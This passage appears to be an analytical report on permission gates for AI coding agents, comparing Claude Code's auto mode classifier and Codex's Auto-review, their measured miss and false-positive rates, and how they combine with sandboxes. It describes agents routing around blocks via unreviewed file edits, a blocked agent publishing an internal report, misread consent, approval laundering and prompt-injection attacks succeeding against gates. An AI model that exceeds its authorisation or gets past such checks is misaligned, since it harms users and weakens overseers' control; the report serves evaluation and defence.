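The 93 actions that skipped the classifier, 36.8% of the total, were all file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allowed without review. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in that folder, and when the agent could not find the usual command, it often edited the list instead. Ji and colleagues don't regard this as evasion, because the agent was using the most natural tool available. The gap mattered most for deleting stored files, where auto mode allowed 78 of 84 dangerous actions, 49 of them edits.

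The 36.8% partly reflects the design of the test. A real cloud storage service keeps its files on a server, so editing a local list would not delete them. But some projects keep files in the project folder that control live systems, such as server definitions that another program later applies. Ordinary edits to those files would also skip the classifier.

A better model can't fix this, because the model never receives the action. Claude Code would have to send the classifier more edits. It now sends edits of certain protected files, but not of ordinary project files. Users who know which other files matter can write rules for them. According to Anthropic, deny rules block in every permission mode, and Claude Code also applies "ask" rules, which prompt the user, before it consults the classifier.

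Having the classifier check more actions would not have been enough on its own, because it had already checked 64 of the 115 actions that auto mode missed. If it had also checked the dangerous edits and missed them at the same rate, the overall miss rate would still have been about 70%.

The 81.0% is far above the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported for real overeager actions. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a different workload, since their test deliberately places authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. They also used one agent model, ran each prompt once, and tested the April 2026 version of the classifier, before Anthropic changed its model and added to its input.

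Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% without a gate to 32.8%, or four more tasks out of 128. The largest gain was in restarting services, where five more tasks were completed safely. The paper attributes this gain to the classifier blocking unauthorised restarts, but it reports only one blocked dangerous action in that group, so chance may explain much of the gain.

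Codex has a different coverage gap because Auto-review examines only escalations. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves Auto-review out of its comparison of gates because, under the default sandbox, most of the harms in its tests occur inside the workspace and would never reach the reviewer.

### Facts that the classifier does not have

The classifier allowed 64 of the 91 dangerous actions it judged. Ji and colleagues suspect this happened because it responds to how many things a command affects and pays too little attention to who owns them. The miss rate was 94.4% when the prompt named a single target and 77.6% when it described a wide range. On this account, the classifier would see deleting a single branch that belongs to a colleague as routine, but deleting a dozen branches as risky.

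The evidence for that trend is weak. The mix of jobs differs between the levels, the pattern is much less regular within each job, and the two confidence intervals overlap, although the paper states otherwise. Still, without tool output, the classifier often can't tell where a target's name came from or who owns the target, as with job `abc123`.

A better model can't supply that missing evidence. Rather than restore all the tool output, Anthropic has added selected information. Besides the `git status` check before commands that could discard unsaved work, it has introduced two remedies:

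- **Repository visibility.** Before a push or a pull request (a proposal to merge code), auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The same push can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes.
- **Data-handling rules.** The policy now distinguishes secrets from other confidential information and specifies where the agent may access and share each.

These remedies work when engineers can foresee which fact will matter, but they don't give the classifier ownership information for an arbitrary job on a company's cluster.

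Sometimes the missing fact is in the code that a command runs. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, which tells a build tool to remove old output and compile the project again. The clean-up step deletes only temporary build files in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another. The request and the command are identical, so a gate that reads only those has to make the same decision for both projects.

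Their own gate, CAPER, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there without network access, and records which files it changed, which credentials it read and which connections it attempted. A model reads a short report of these effects together with the user's task. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the model rejected the command.

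Wu and colleagues tested CAPER, a model-based gate, on 102 tasks in which a project tool deletes or overwrites a file it should have left alone. Each task was paired with a harmless one that had the same request and command. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 6.9% when CAPER replaced its classifier. Both gates used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the comparison is fair, but the 62.7% rate was not measured with the model Anthropic supplies for auto mode.

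They then varied what the approving model read, using CAPER's own test program:

| What the approving model read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Whole conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Whole conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Weaker model: whole conversation | 25.5% | 53.9% |
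| Weaker model: whole conversation and observed effects | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Giving the model the conversation reduced harm but led it to block more of the harmless twins. Asking it to predict the command's effects reduced harm further, but it still blocked most of the twins because a prediction left it uncertain. It could tell dangerous tasks from their harmless twins only when it saw the observed effects. Model quality still mattered, because the weaker model blocked far fewer twins after reading the observed effects but also let more harm through. More context isn't always better. Given just the command and its observed effects, the stronger model allowed harm in 1.0% of the dangerous tasks and blocked no twins.

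Running a command first adds only about half a second to each approved command. A larger limitation is that a snapshot restores only the container. In Action B, a snapshot could not bring back branches deleted from the server, so the trial run has to block the request before it leaves. The trial run can therefore show the model that the command tried to contact the server, but not what the server would have done. Wu and colleagues did not test CAPER against attackers who adapt to it.

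### Consent that does not cover the action

A gate can have the relevant information and still misjudge what the user agreed to. Anthropic examined actions that auto mode had wrongly allowed and found that in most cases the classifier had identified the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion. It had then relied on something in the conversation that resembled consent, without checking whether that consent covered the action's full effects.

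In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request). A force-push might be part of that, but the user had not mentioned one. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that single approval as permission for the next action.

This analysis rests on few cases. A 17% miss rate on Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions is about nine misses, so "most" may mean only five or six. But the explanation is also supported by the fast filter's results. The filter alone missed 6.6% of those actions, so more than half of the misses occurred when the reasoning step cleared something the filter had flagged. We would expect this if careful reasoning can produce an excuse for allowing an action.

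*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agent defences leave open, also shows how much weight auto mode gives to the user's words. Auto mode blocked some calls when the instruction to make them was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, but allowed every call when the same instruction was in the user's message. This is broadly how Anthropic designed auto mode, since an explicit request can authorise most actions. The difficult cases are those where the user said something related but less specific.

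Anthropic tried to correct the misreadings by rewriting the classifier's prompt, but as of March 2026 it had found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Stricter wording also blocks actions that users did intend. A stronger model may do better, as OpenAI's researchers found with their own reviewer.

The hard-deny rules change the design by removing user consent from the decision. Even a user who wants to send code or secrets to an outsider has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This approach suits only a few kinds of action. It doesn't suit a force-push, for example, which is often legitimate because the user has consented to it.

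### The same operation with and without permission

Some gates barely respond to authorisation. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping an operation fixed and changing only the evidence that somebody had permitted it. For instance, a refund may be lawful while an employee holds a delegation to issue refunds and forbidden after a manager revokes it. Three security experts labelled the cases. The test set had 80 lawful and 80 forbidden cases, so a gate that ignored the evidence and always gave the same answer would be right half the time.

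The study tested eight combinations of a model and a review format, none of them from Claude Code or Codex. Two, based on Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, judged all 160 cases correctly. At the other extreme, Qwen3Guard allowed every lawful request but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Its developers built it to recognise harmful content, which a refund request doesn't contain.

A suitable model can therefore fix this failure when its input contains the evidence of permission, but it may not do so everywhere. On a second set of 1,215 requests, which used formal access policies from public software projects, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time and gpt-oss-safeguard only 84.2%. Most of gpt-oss-safeguard's errors were refusals of lawful requests, of which it refused 174 out of 767.

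A gate can also block actions without judging them, which a count of blocks can hide. In one run, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B had to explain its decision in a structured format. It blocked all 80 forbidden requests, but 58 of those blocks occurred because its reply contained no usable decision. It allowed only 10 of the 80 lawful requests. When Jing and colleagues forced the replies into a valid format, the gate still blocked all 80 forbidden requests and allowed 71 lawful ones. In some later runs with the valid format, a few forbidden requests got through. Claude Code and Codex also block an action when the reviewer's reply is unusable, so a block by either gate does not prove that its model recognised a danger.

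Text crafted to mislead a gate can also change its verdict. Context that Anthropic added helped cut auto mode's miss rate on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%, but neither more context nor a better model has eliminated the problem.

### When the approved action does something else

A correct approval protects the user only if the harness carries out the action the reviewer approved. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft, examines whether Claude Code does this after a person approves a command or writes an allow rule. The protection can fail in two ways. The harness may run a call that the approval did not cover, for example because it comes from a different agent or a later session. Or the call may match the approval exactly but have effects that don't appear in its text, because a command can start other programs.

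In one scenario, an approved command had an effect outside its approval in 9 of 20 runs. In 8 of those 9, the agent had issued the command exactly as approved. Wang then designed a check that ties each approval to a particular user, agent, session, tool, set of arguments, scope and expiry time, and applied it to 118 recorded runs. It stopped the calls from a different agent or session, though Wang had simulated the earlier session. It changed the outcome of only one of the 20 runs above, because the recorded details of the call were usually the same whether or not the extra effect occurred.

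These numbers don't measure how often approvals go wrong in practice, because Wang built the environments that produced the mismatches and defined what each approval covered. The study covers human approvals and allow rules, not classifier verdicts, but a classifier that approves a command based on its text has no more control over the command's later effects than a person does. A better model could sometimes predict such an effect, but preventing it requires checking the effect itself. A kernel-level sandbox checks each operation as it happens, while CAPER checks the effects before keeping or discarding them.

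A gate that judges actions one at a time can also approve every step of a sequence that is harmful only as a whole, so some review has to cover the session's history. Auto mode does such a review when a subagent finishes.

### Why false positives are failures too

Blocking harmless work wastes time and affects safety by changing what the agent and the user do next. In AmPermBench, the classifier blocked nearly a third of the harmless actions it judged. It was stricter on live systems than on test systems. Auto mode's overall false-positive rate rose from 9.2% on test systems to 34.8% on live ones, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. Thirteen of the 22 false blocks were in the service-restart tasks, where the agent inflated the count by retrying blocked commands one by one.

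Anthropic considers a false block a minor problem because it usually means just one more attempt. That is reasonable if false blocks are rare. At the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured on its own traffic, the chance of at least one false block in 100 harmless actions is about one in three, if errors are independent. But repeated false blocks can bring back the approval prompts that auto mode was meant to replace for interactive users.

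A blocked agent also looks for another way to do the task, which may be safer or more dangerous. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, CAPER blocked a deployment tool that would have overwritten a source file. The agent then read the deployment script and copied the files itself, completing the task without overwriting the source file. In Action C, by contrast, the agent's fallback after a failed upload was to publish an internal report. The edits in AmPermBench were often fallbacks too, made with a tool that the classifier did not review.

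An informative refusal may make the agent more likely to fall back on a safe approach. With CAPER inside Claude Code, the agent safely completed 40.2% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 7.8% under auto mode. Some of that difference comes from CAPER preventing more harm, and in over half of the tasks with CAPER, the agent did no harm but also didn't finish the job.

The most damaging response to false positives is to switch the gate off. Jing and colleagues warn that frustrated users may do this or grant the agent broader permissions, but they did not measure how often it happens. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because fatigue from manual permission prompts was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. A gate that blocks too much could have the same effect.

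A stricter gate can protect less than a more lenient one if its false blocks lead more users to turn it off. Suppose one gate misses 5% of dangerous actions, and 20% of users turn it off. If all users face the same dangers, 24% of dangerous actions go through. A gate that misses 15%, but that only 5% of users turn off, lets through about 19%.

The simplest way to stop a classifier from blocking routine internal work is to give it more context. Anthropic lets an organisation list the repositories, storage and domains it trusts. The list has to be accurate, because a leak to a destination listed by mistake would also look routine to the classifier.

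A better model can reduce both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. On Jing and colleagues' formal policies, replacing Qwen3.5-9B with Qwen3.5-27B cut wrongful approvals from 261 to 1 and raised the number of lawful requests approved from 656 to 757. Requiring a second model to agree is less dependable. When gpt-oss-safeguard reviewed the requests Qwen3.5-27B had approved, it rejected the one wrongful request but also 171 lawful ones.

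For live systems, Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a high-risk action that appears authorised, instead of refusing it. Where the gate would have wrongly blocked an action, the user would then only have to answer one question. If such questions were rare and named the exact target, users might read them more carefully than routine prompts.

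## What do the measured error rates show?

Anthropic and OpenAI measured most of the published error rates themselves, on cases they had collected or generated. The outside firms Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs later tested auto mode in projects with Anthropic. The table lists error rates, so OpenAI's 90.3% recall (the share of dangerous actions caught) appears as a miss rate of 9.7%.

| Gate and publication date | Error | Cases | Measured by | Rate |
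|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | Harmless actions blocked | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Anthropic | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | Overeager actions missed | 52 actions from real sessions | Anthropic | 17% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | Data leaks missed | 1,000 synthetic attempts | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | User-approved requests rejected | Sample of OpenAI's internal sessions | Trębacz and colleagues | 0.9% |
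| Auto-review, April 2026 | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic | Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Prompt injections missed, three selected categories | Synthetic | Trębacz and colleagues | 0.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Prompt injections missed, all categories | Synthetic | Trębacz and colleagues | 9.8% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Planted dangerous commands missed | 1,053 sessions with paid testers | Anthropic, with a research vendor | 11% |
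| Auto mode, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks missed | Attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | 7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Prompt injections that succeeded | 72 scenarios, ten attempts each | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | 0% |
| Auto-review, August 2026 | Prompt injections that succeeded | The same 72 scenarios | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | 5.83% |

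Most of these rates are not directly comparable. For example, Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of tool calls, while OpenAI's 0.9% is a share of escalations, which made up about 7% of actions in OpenAI's illustrative snapshot.

### How much 52 actions can show

An error rate measured on a small sample may differ a lot from the true rate across many similar cases. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples.

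Suppose Anthropic's 17% means 9 misses among 52 overeager actions. Wilson's method, a common choice for small samples, uses the number of cases *n*, the observed rate *p* and the constant *z* = 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The March classifier missed 9 of 52 overeager actions, or about 17%. Because the sample is small, the confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 9% to 30%.

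The count of nine is a guess. The fast filter's 6.6% miss rate on the same 52 actions works out to 3.4 actions, which isn't a whole number, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Averaging reduces the effect of randomness in the classifier, but the sample still contains only 52 different actions.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier might also find harder to detect.

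The 1,000 synthetic leaks give a narrower interval, about 4% to 7%. It doesn't overlap with the interval for overeager actions, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Sending secrets to an unknown address is probably easier to recognise as wrong than a deletion the user partly requested.

The false-positive rate has the firmest statistical basis. If 0.4% means 40 blocks in 10,000 calls, the confidence interval is roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. But all the calls came from Anthropic's staff, and the company doesn't explain how it established that they were harmless. If it assumed they were, some of the 40 blocks may have been correct.

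A count of blocks is weak evidence that a gate works, because a gate can also block harmless actions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, the payroll company, included a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996²⁶), if errors are independent. False blocks alone could therefore produce Gusto's figure.

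### What OpenAI counted as a miss

Trębacz and colleagues give no sample sizes for their safety tests, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals. The results also depend heavily on which cases they count. Auto-review caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data to outsiders. Across all categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering, it caught 90.2%, which raises the miss rate from 0.7% to 9.8%.

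Auto-review reportedly allowed most of the additional cases because the harm was not serious enough to block, and researchers often agreed with it. If so, some of the "misses" are labeling errors, and the rate depends on someone's view of how much harm is acceptable.

Auto-review's 96.1% recall on the hard version of MonitoringBench, a test collection, uses a different unit, the session. Auto-review counts as catching an attack if it would reject any action in the session. Suppose an attack takes three steps and a gate has an independent 66% chance of catching each one. The gate would catch about 96% of attacks (1 − 0.34³) while missing about a third of the individual steps. Per-session recall is a fair measure if blocking one step prevents the harm, but misleading if the first step has already done damage.

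Some of the Auto-review rejections counted in the 0.9% rate may have been correct. OpenAI measured that rate on requests that users had approved, and users approve some requests without reading them.

### People and auto mode on the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of auto mode and human review. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

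The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the other counts follow from those:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode's advantage is far too large to be due to chance. The table also suggests that these testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

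Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have approved commands more readily from the start.

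These results may not apply to ordinary work. The testers were in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a developer might take more care with a production database. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study did not test cases where the danger depends on what the user meant, as with the branches in Action B. A user has an advantage in those cases.

Two omissions make the 89% harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the study used. If the vendor reused a few commands many times, the 1,053 sessions would be strong evidence about people but much weaker evidence about the classifier, which would have judged near-copies of the same cases. Anthropic also doesn't report how often either reviewer stopped harmless commands in this study, even though a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

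### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

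Harm at severity level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested. This comparison covers real projects and their consequences, unlike the experiment with testers.

However, auto mode was optional at that time, and the people who turned it on may have had different habits or given the agent safer tasks. The grades came from a model that can make mistakes, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, so the size of the uncertainty is unknown.

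The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto-mode sessions ran longer. Serious harm in flagged sessions would affect 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Without the real flagging rates, the study supports auto mode only weakly.

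### Attacks inserted by Apollo Research

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which testers inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions, used fixed test collections such as MonitoringBench, and ran dynamic tests. It gives no error rates, so the published figures come from Anthropic.

Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the classifier. Both figures combine attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and a held-out set that Anthropic never saw. On the held-out set, the new version caught half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old miss rate on this set was also 12%, the new rate would be about 8% (0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%). The held-out rate is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks of the same kind, because Anthropic could not tune the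 classifier to that set.

These error rates depend on which step the tester labels as the attack. Apollo Research asks whether a gate should intervene when the agent introduces a risky change, or only when the agent runs or publishes it. A gate that allows the change but would have blocked its publication scores a miss if the tester labels the change as the attack, and a catch if only the publication counts.

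### Prompt injections against Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare how well the two products resist prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft or financial fraud.

| Agent model | Attacks that succeeded without a gate | Attacks that succeeded with the product's gate |
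|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Without a gate, the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The average success rate of 0.09% corresponds to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, if it covers the same three models with 720 attempts each. The drop from two successes to zero, which Anthropic presents as evidence for auto mode, could easily be chance.

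For GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages correspond to 137 successful injections without a gate and 42 with Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. The test is therefore better evidence for Auto-review's ability to stop prompt injections than for auto mode's. Even so, Codex with its gate did worse than Claude Code without one, and users care about how the whole product performs.

Several details limit the comparison between companies:

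- **Attacks.** The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models compared. They may work better or worse on other models.
- **Settings.** GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort.
- **Browser.** Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, which left out safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks, so this may matter more for Codex.
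- **Version.** Anthropic acknowledges that OpenAI's update of Auto-review shortly before publication could change the results.

*Ajar* proposes a way to separate the gate's performance from the agent's. An attack success rate counts only calls that the agent makes. If the agent ignores an injection, the attack fails even if the gate would have allowed the attacker's call.

In one example, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. A planted instruction asks it to redirect a different payment to the attacker. *Ajar* presents both calls to the gate, whether or not an agent would propose them, along with others that the task doesn't need. It then calculates:

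leakage = total weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of all unneeded calls

The weights range from 1 for an unnecessary read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person. A second score, the share of needed calls that the gate allows, keeps a gate from scoring well by refusing everything. The leakage score varied with the model making the decisions and across repeated runs of the same questions.

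### What zero successes in 720 attempts can show

The true success rate can be above zero even when every attempt in a test fails. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

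For 720 attempts, the upper bound is 3/720, or about 0.4%. But ten attempts at one scenario are unlikely to be independent, because a model that detects a planted instruction the first time will probably detect it again. If all ten attempts at each scenario always had the same outcome, the effective sample size would be 72, and the bound would be 3/72, or about 4%.

The correct bound probably lies between these extremes. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is 720/(1 + 9*r*), where *r* is the correlation between attempts at the same scenario. If *r* = 0.5, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound is about 2.3%. Running each scenario another ten times would barely increase the effective sample size, so a much tighter bound would require new scenarios.

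The same caution applies to Auto-review's 5.83%. The interval is about 4% to 8% if all 720 attempts are treated as independent, but about 2% to 14% if the 72 scenarios are treated as the sample. The wider interval overlaps with the range of 0% to 4% for a Claude model. Claude Code probably resisted these attacks better, but the evidence is weaker than 720 independent attempts would provide.

### What independent tests found

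In October 2026, Wu and colleagues published a test of auto mode on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of reasonable development requests that cause a specific harm if the agent carries them out naively. With auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without a gate. The share of tasks completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 44.0%, partly because the agent more often declined or stopped to ask.

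These percentages are shares of all tasks, including those in which the agent never attempted anything dangerous, so 14.8% is not a miss rate. As a rough substitute, dividing 14.8 by 19.7 shows that about 75% of the harm remained. On the 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a project tool, the figures were 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without a gate, so about 88% remained. Both results are much closer to the 81% miss rate in AmPermBench than to Anthropic's 17%, which again shows that the rate depends strongly on the workload.

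The estimate is rough because the agent without a gate ran in a different harness, which may account for part of the difference. Wu and colleagues also ran each task only once, and GPT-5.6 Luna again replaced auto mode's usual classifier model. In 233 of the SABER tasks, the user explicitly asks for something that the state of the project shows to be dangerous. Auto mode treats an explicit request as permission for most actions, so some of these harms may reflect its policy rather than a mistake by its model.

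The choice of agent affected the harm rate more than the gate did. Without any gate, 52.7% of the tasks ended in harm when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the agent, compared with 19.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Changing the agent model can therefore change the harm rate sharply even if the gate stays the same.

The wording of a gate's policy can also have a large effect on its error rates. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models on 2,643 synthetic tool calls against 28 rules. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised recall on all 23 models available for the comparison, by between 5.5 and 26.1 percentage points. With the added examples, one model, Jev 1.14, caught 98.2% of dangerous calls, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of the 252 harmless actions, down from 30.6%.

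Beno works for Agent Approve, a vendor in this field, and did not report results for auto mode or Auto-review. The experiment still shows that an error rate applies to a complete configuration, because the same model made about six times as many misses with one version of the rules as with another. Anthropic has changed both the classifier's model and its rules since March, so its 17% figure applies to a version that users no longer run by default.

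### Attackers who adapt

According to Willison (2026), Anthropic's Cat Wu told a conference audience before the August results came out that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". No test on a fixed set of attacks can establish that. A confidence interval from such a test applies to future attacks only if they come from the same population as the tested ones. An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack until it works, so the interval does not apply to those attacks.

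Suppose there are 10,000 possible attacks, of which 10 always succeed and the rest always fail. A random attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, and a test of 720 random attacks has about a 49% chance of finding none that succeed (0.999⁷²⁰). An attacker who finds one of the 10 can repeat it and succeed every time, so the 0.1% rate, though accurate for random attacks, does not apply to that attacker.

More test cases would narrow the interval around the average error rate, but security against an adaptive attacker depends on the worst case the attacker can find and how much time and money it takes to find it. A test could measure that effort by letting skilled people revise their attacks after each failure. The result would still depend on their skill and budget, so a better attacker might succeed where they failed.

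*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules). Trębacz and colleagues also acknowledge that testers found cases where Auto-review could be misled.

Soon after auto mode became the default in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that his attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He ran each of three variants five times. By his paraphrase, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed and that auto mode is a convenience feature with "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

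Five runs are too few to estimate a rate. Three successes in five give an interval from about 23% to 88%, and Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. Still, the runs are enough to show that the attack works often. If its true success rate were 0.4%, the chance of three or more successes in five independent runs would be less than one in a million.

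Rehberger's result is consistent with the zero rate that Trajectory Labs measured for the same model. Trajectory Labs averaged over scenarios optimised against an older model, while Rehberger developed his attack for this one. To protect against such attacks, he recommends operating-system isolation and control of outgoing network traffic.

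## What happens to the guarantees when a gate and a sandbox are combined?

A gate can judge whether the user authorised an action, and a sandbox can guarantee that certain operations never happen. Claude Code and Codex both let users combine the two. Whether the sandbox's guarantee still holds depends on what the gate's approval can change.

The sandbox guarantees that no process in the sandboxed tree writes outside the permitted set of files, for every program and every input. If a gate can approve running commands outside the sandbox, the session as a whole keeps this guarantee only if the gate never wrongly approves a harmful command, because an approved command runs with the user's full rights. When the gate is a language model, nobody can rule out an input that leads it to make this mistake.

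If the gate can only stop a command or let it start inside the sandbox, the sandbox's guarantee holds even when the gate approves everything. That guarantee covers every program that starts inside the sandbox.

When combined with a gate, the sandbox still guarantees only the limits that the gate cannot waive. At worst, the agent can do everything the sandbox permits without asking, plus everything the gate can approve. If the gate can approve running any command outside the sandbox, the agent could do anything the user's account may do, and the sandbox no longer guarantees any limit.

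The same reasoning applies when a person or a fixed rule waives the limit. In Claude Code, a user might write an allow rule for `curl`, a program that fetches data from web addresses, just to avoid prompts. According to Anthropic, that rule also approves retrying a `curl` command outside the sandbox. OpenAI's (2026) post on how it runs Codex internally gives examples of rules that let the agent view pull requests and inspect server clusters outside the sandbox without approval. These rules are narrow, but each one adds to *W*.

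### Which of the 10,000 actions keep the guarantee?

The illustrative snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues published shows how the rule works out in Codex, where Auto-review judges requests to leave the sandbox.

| What happened | Actions | What limited the action |
|---|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 | The kernel |
| Auto-review approved it | 713 | Auto-review's judgment |
| Auto-review denied it | 7 | It did not run |

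The sandbox guaranteed that none of the 9,280 actions that stayed inside it could write outside the permitted folders, whatever the agent intended, but they could still damage the project itself without any review. For the 713 approved actions, a model's judgment replaced the sandbox limit that the agent had asked to cross. The 7 denied actions did no harm, but only because the model denied them, and it might approve a similar request another time. After 4 of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user.

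OpenAI reports an "effective approval rate" of 99.93% across all actions, which matches (9,280 + 713) ÷ 10,000. This rate measures convenience, which did improve, since interruptions fell from 720 to 3. It doesn't show how many actions kept the kernel's guarantee, because it counts actions that the kernel confined together with actions that a model merely approved.

A guarantee for a whole session is much harder to keep than one for a single action. If approved escalations were spread randomly across actions, a session of 50 actions would have only about a 2.5% chance of containing none (0.9287⁵⁰). They probably cluster in certain tasks, so more sessions would stay entirely inside the sandbox.

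One approval can also affect later actions, because a command that runs outside the sandbox may change parts of the trusted computing base, such as the sandbox's settings or a program that enforces them. The guarantee for the 9,280 therefore assumes that none of the 713 did this. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes or how much access each one granted.

### Four ways to combine them

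The arrangements below differ in what a mistaken approval can cost and in what work they rule out.

| Arrangement | What a mistaken approval can cost | What work becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Gate without a sandbox | Anything the user's account can do | None, apart from what the gate blocks |
| Gate at the sandbox's edge | The same, for each action it releases | None, if the gate approves it |
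| Gate inside a sandbox it cannot open | Permitted files, and whatever permitted servers and credentials allow | Anything the policy omits, until a person changes it |
| Virtual machine around both | Everything inside the machine, and whatever its network access and credentials allow | Work that needs the host's own files, programs or devices |

By default, Claude Code uses a gate without a sandbox. Every shell command that skips or passes the classifier runs with the user's full permissions, so which commands the classifier checks matters as much as how accurately it judges them.

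Codex places its gate at the sandbox boundary. A mistaken approval there can do just as much harm, but the reviewer has far fewer chances to make one. Claude Code works similarly when the user turns on both auto mode and the sandbox. The classifier then judges any retry outside the sandbox, and when a command needs a new network domain, the agent must name the host so that the classifier can review it with the command.

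A Claude Code user can turn on strict sandbox mode, which makes Claude Code ignore the agent's requests to run a command outside the sandbox, whatever the gate's classifier decides. Commands on the user's list of exceptions still run outside the sandbox, however, and the classifier can still approve new domains. An administrator can prevent those approvals by locking the list of domains. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code then blocks every other domain without asking.

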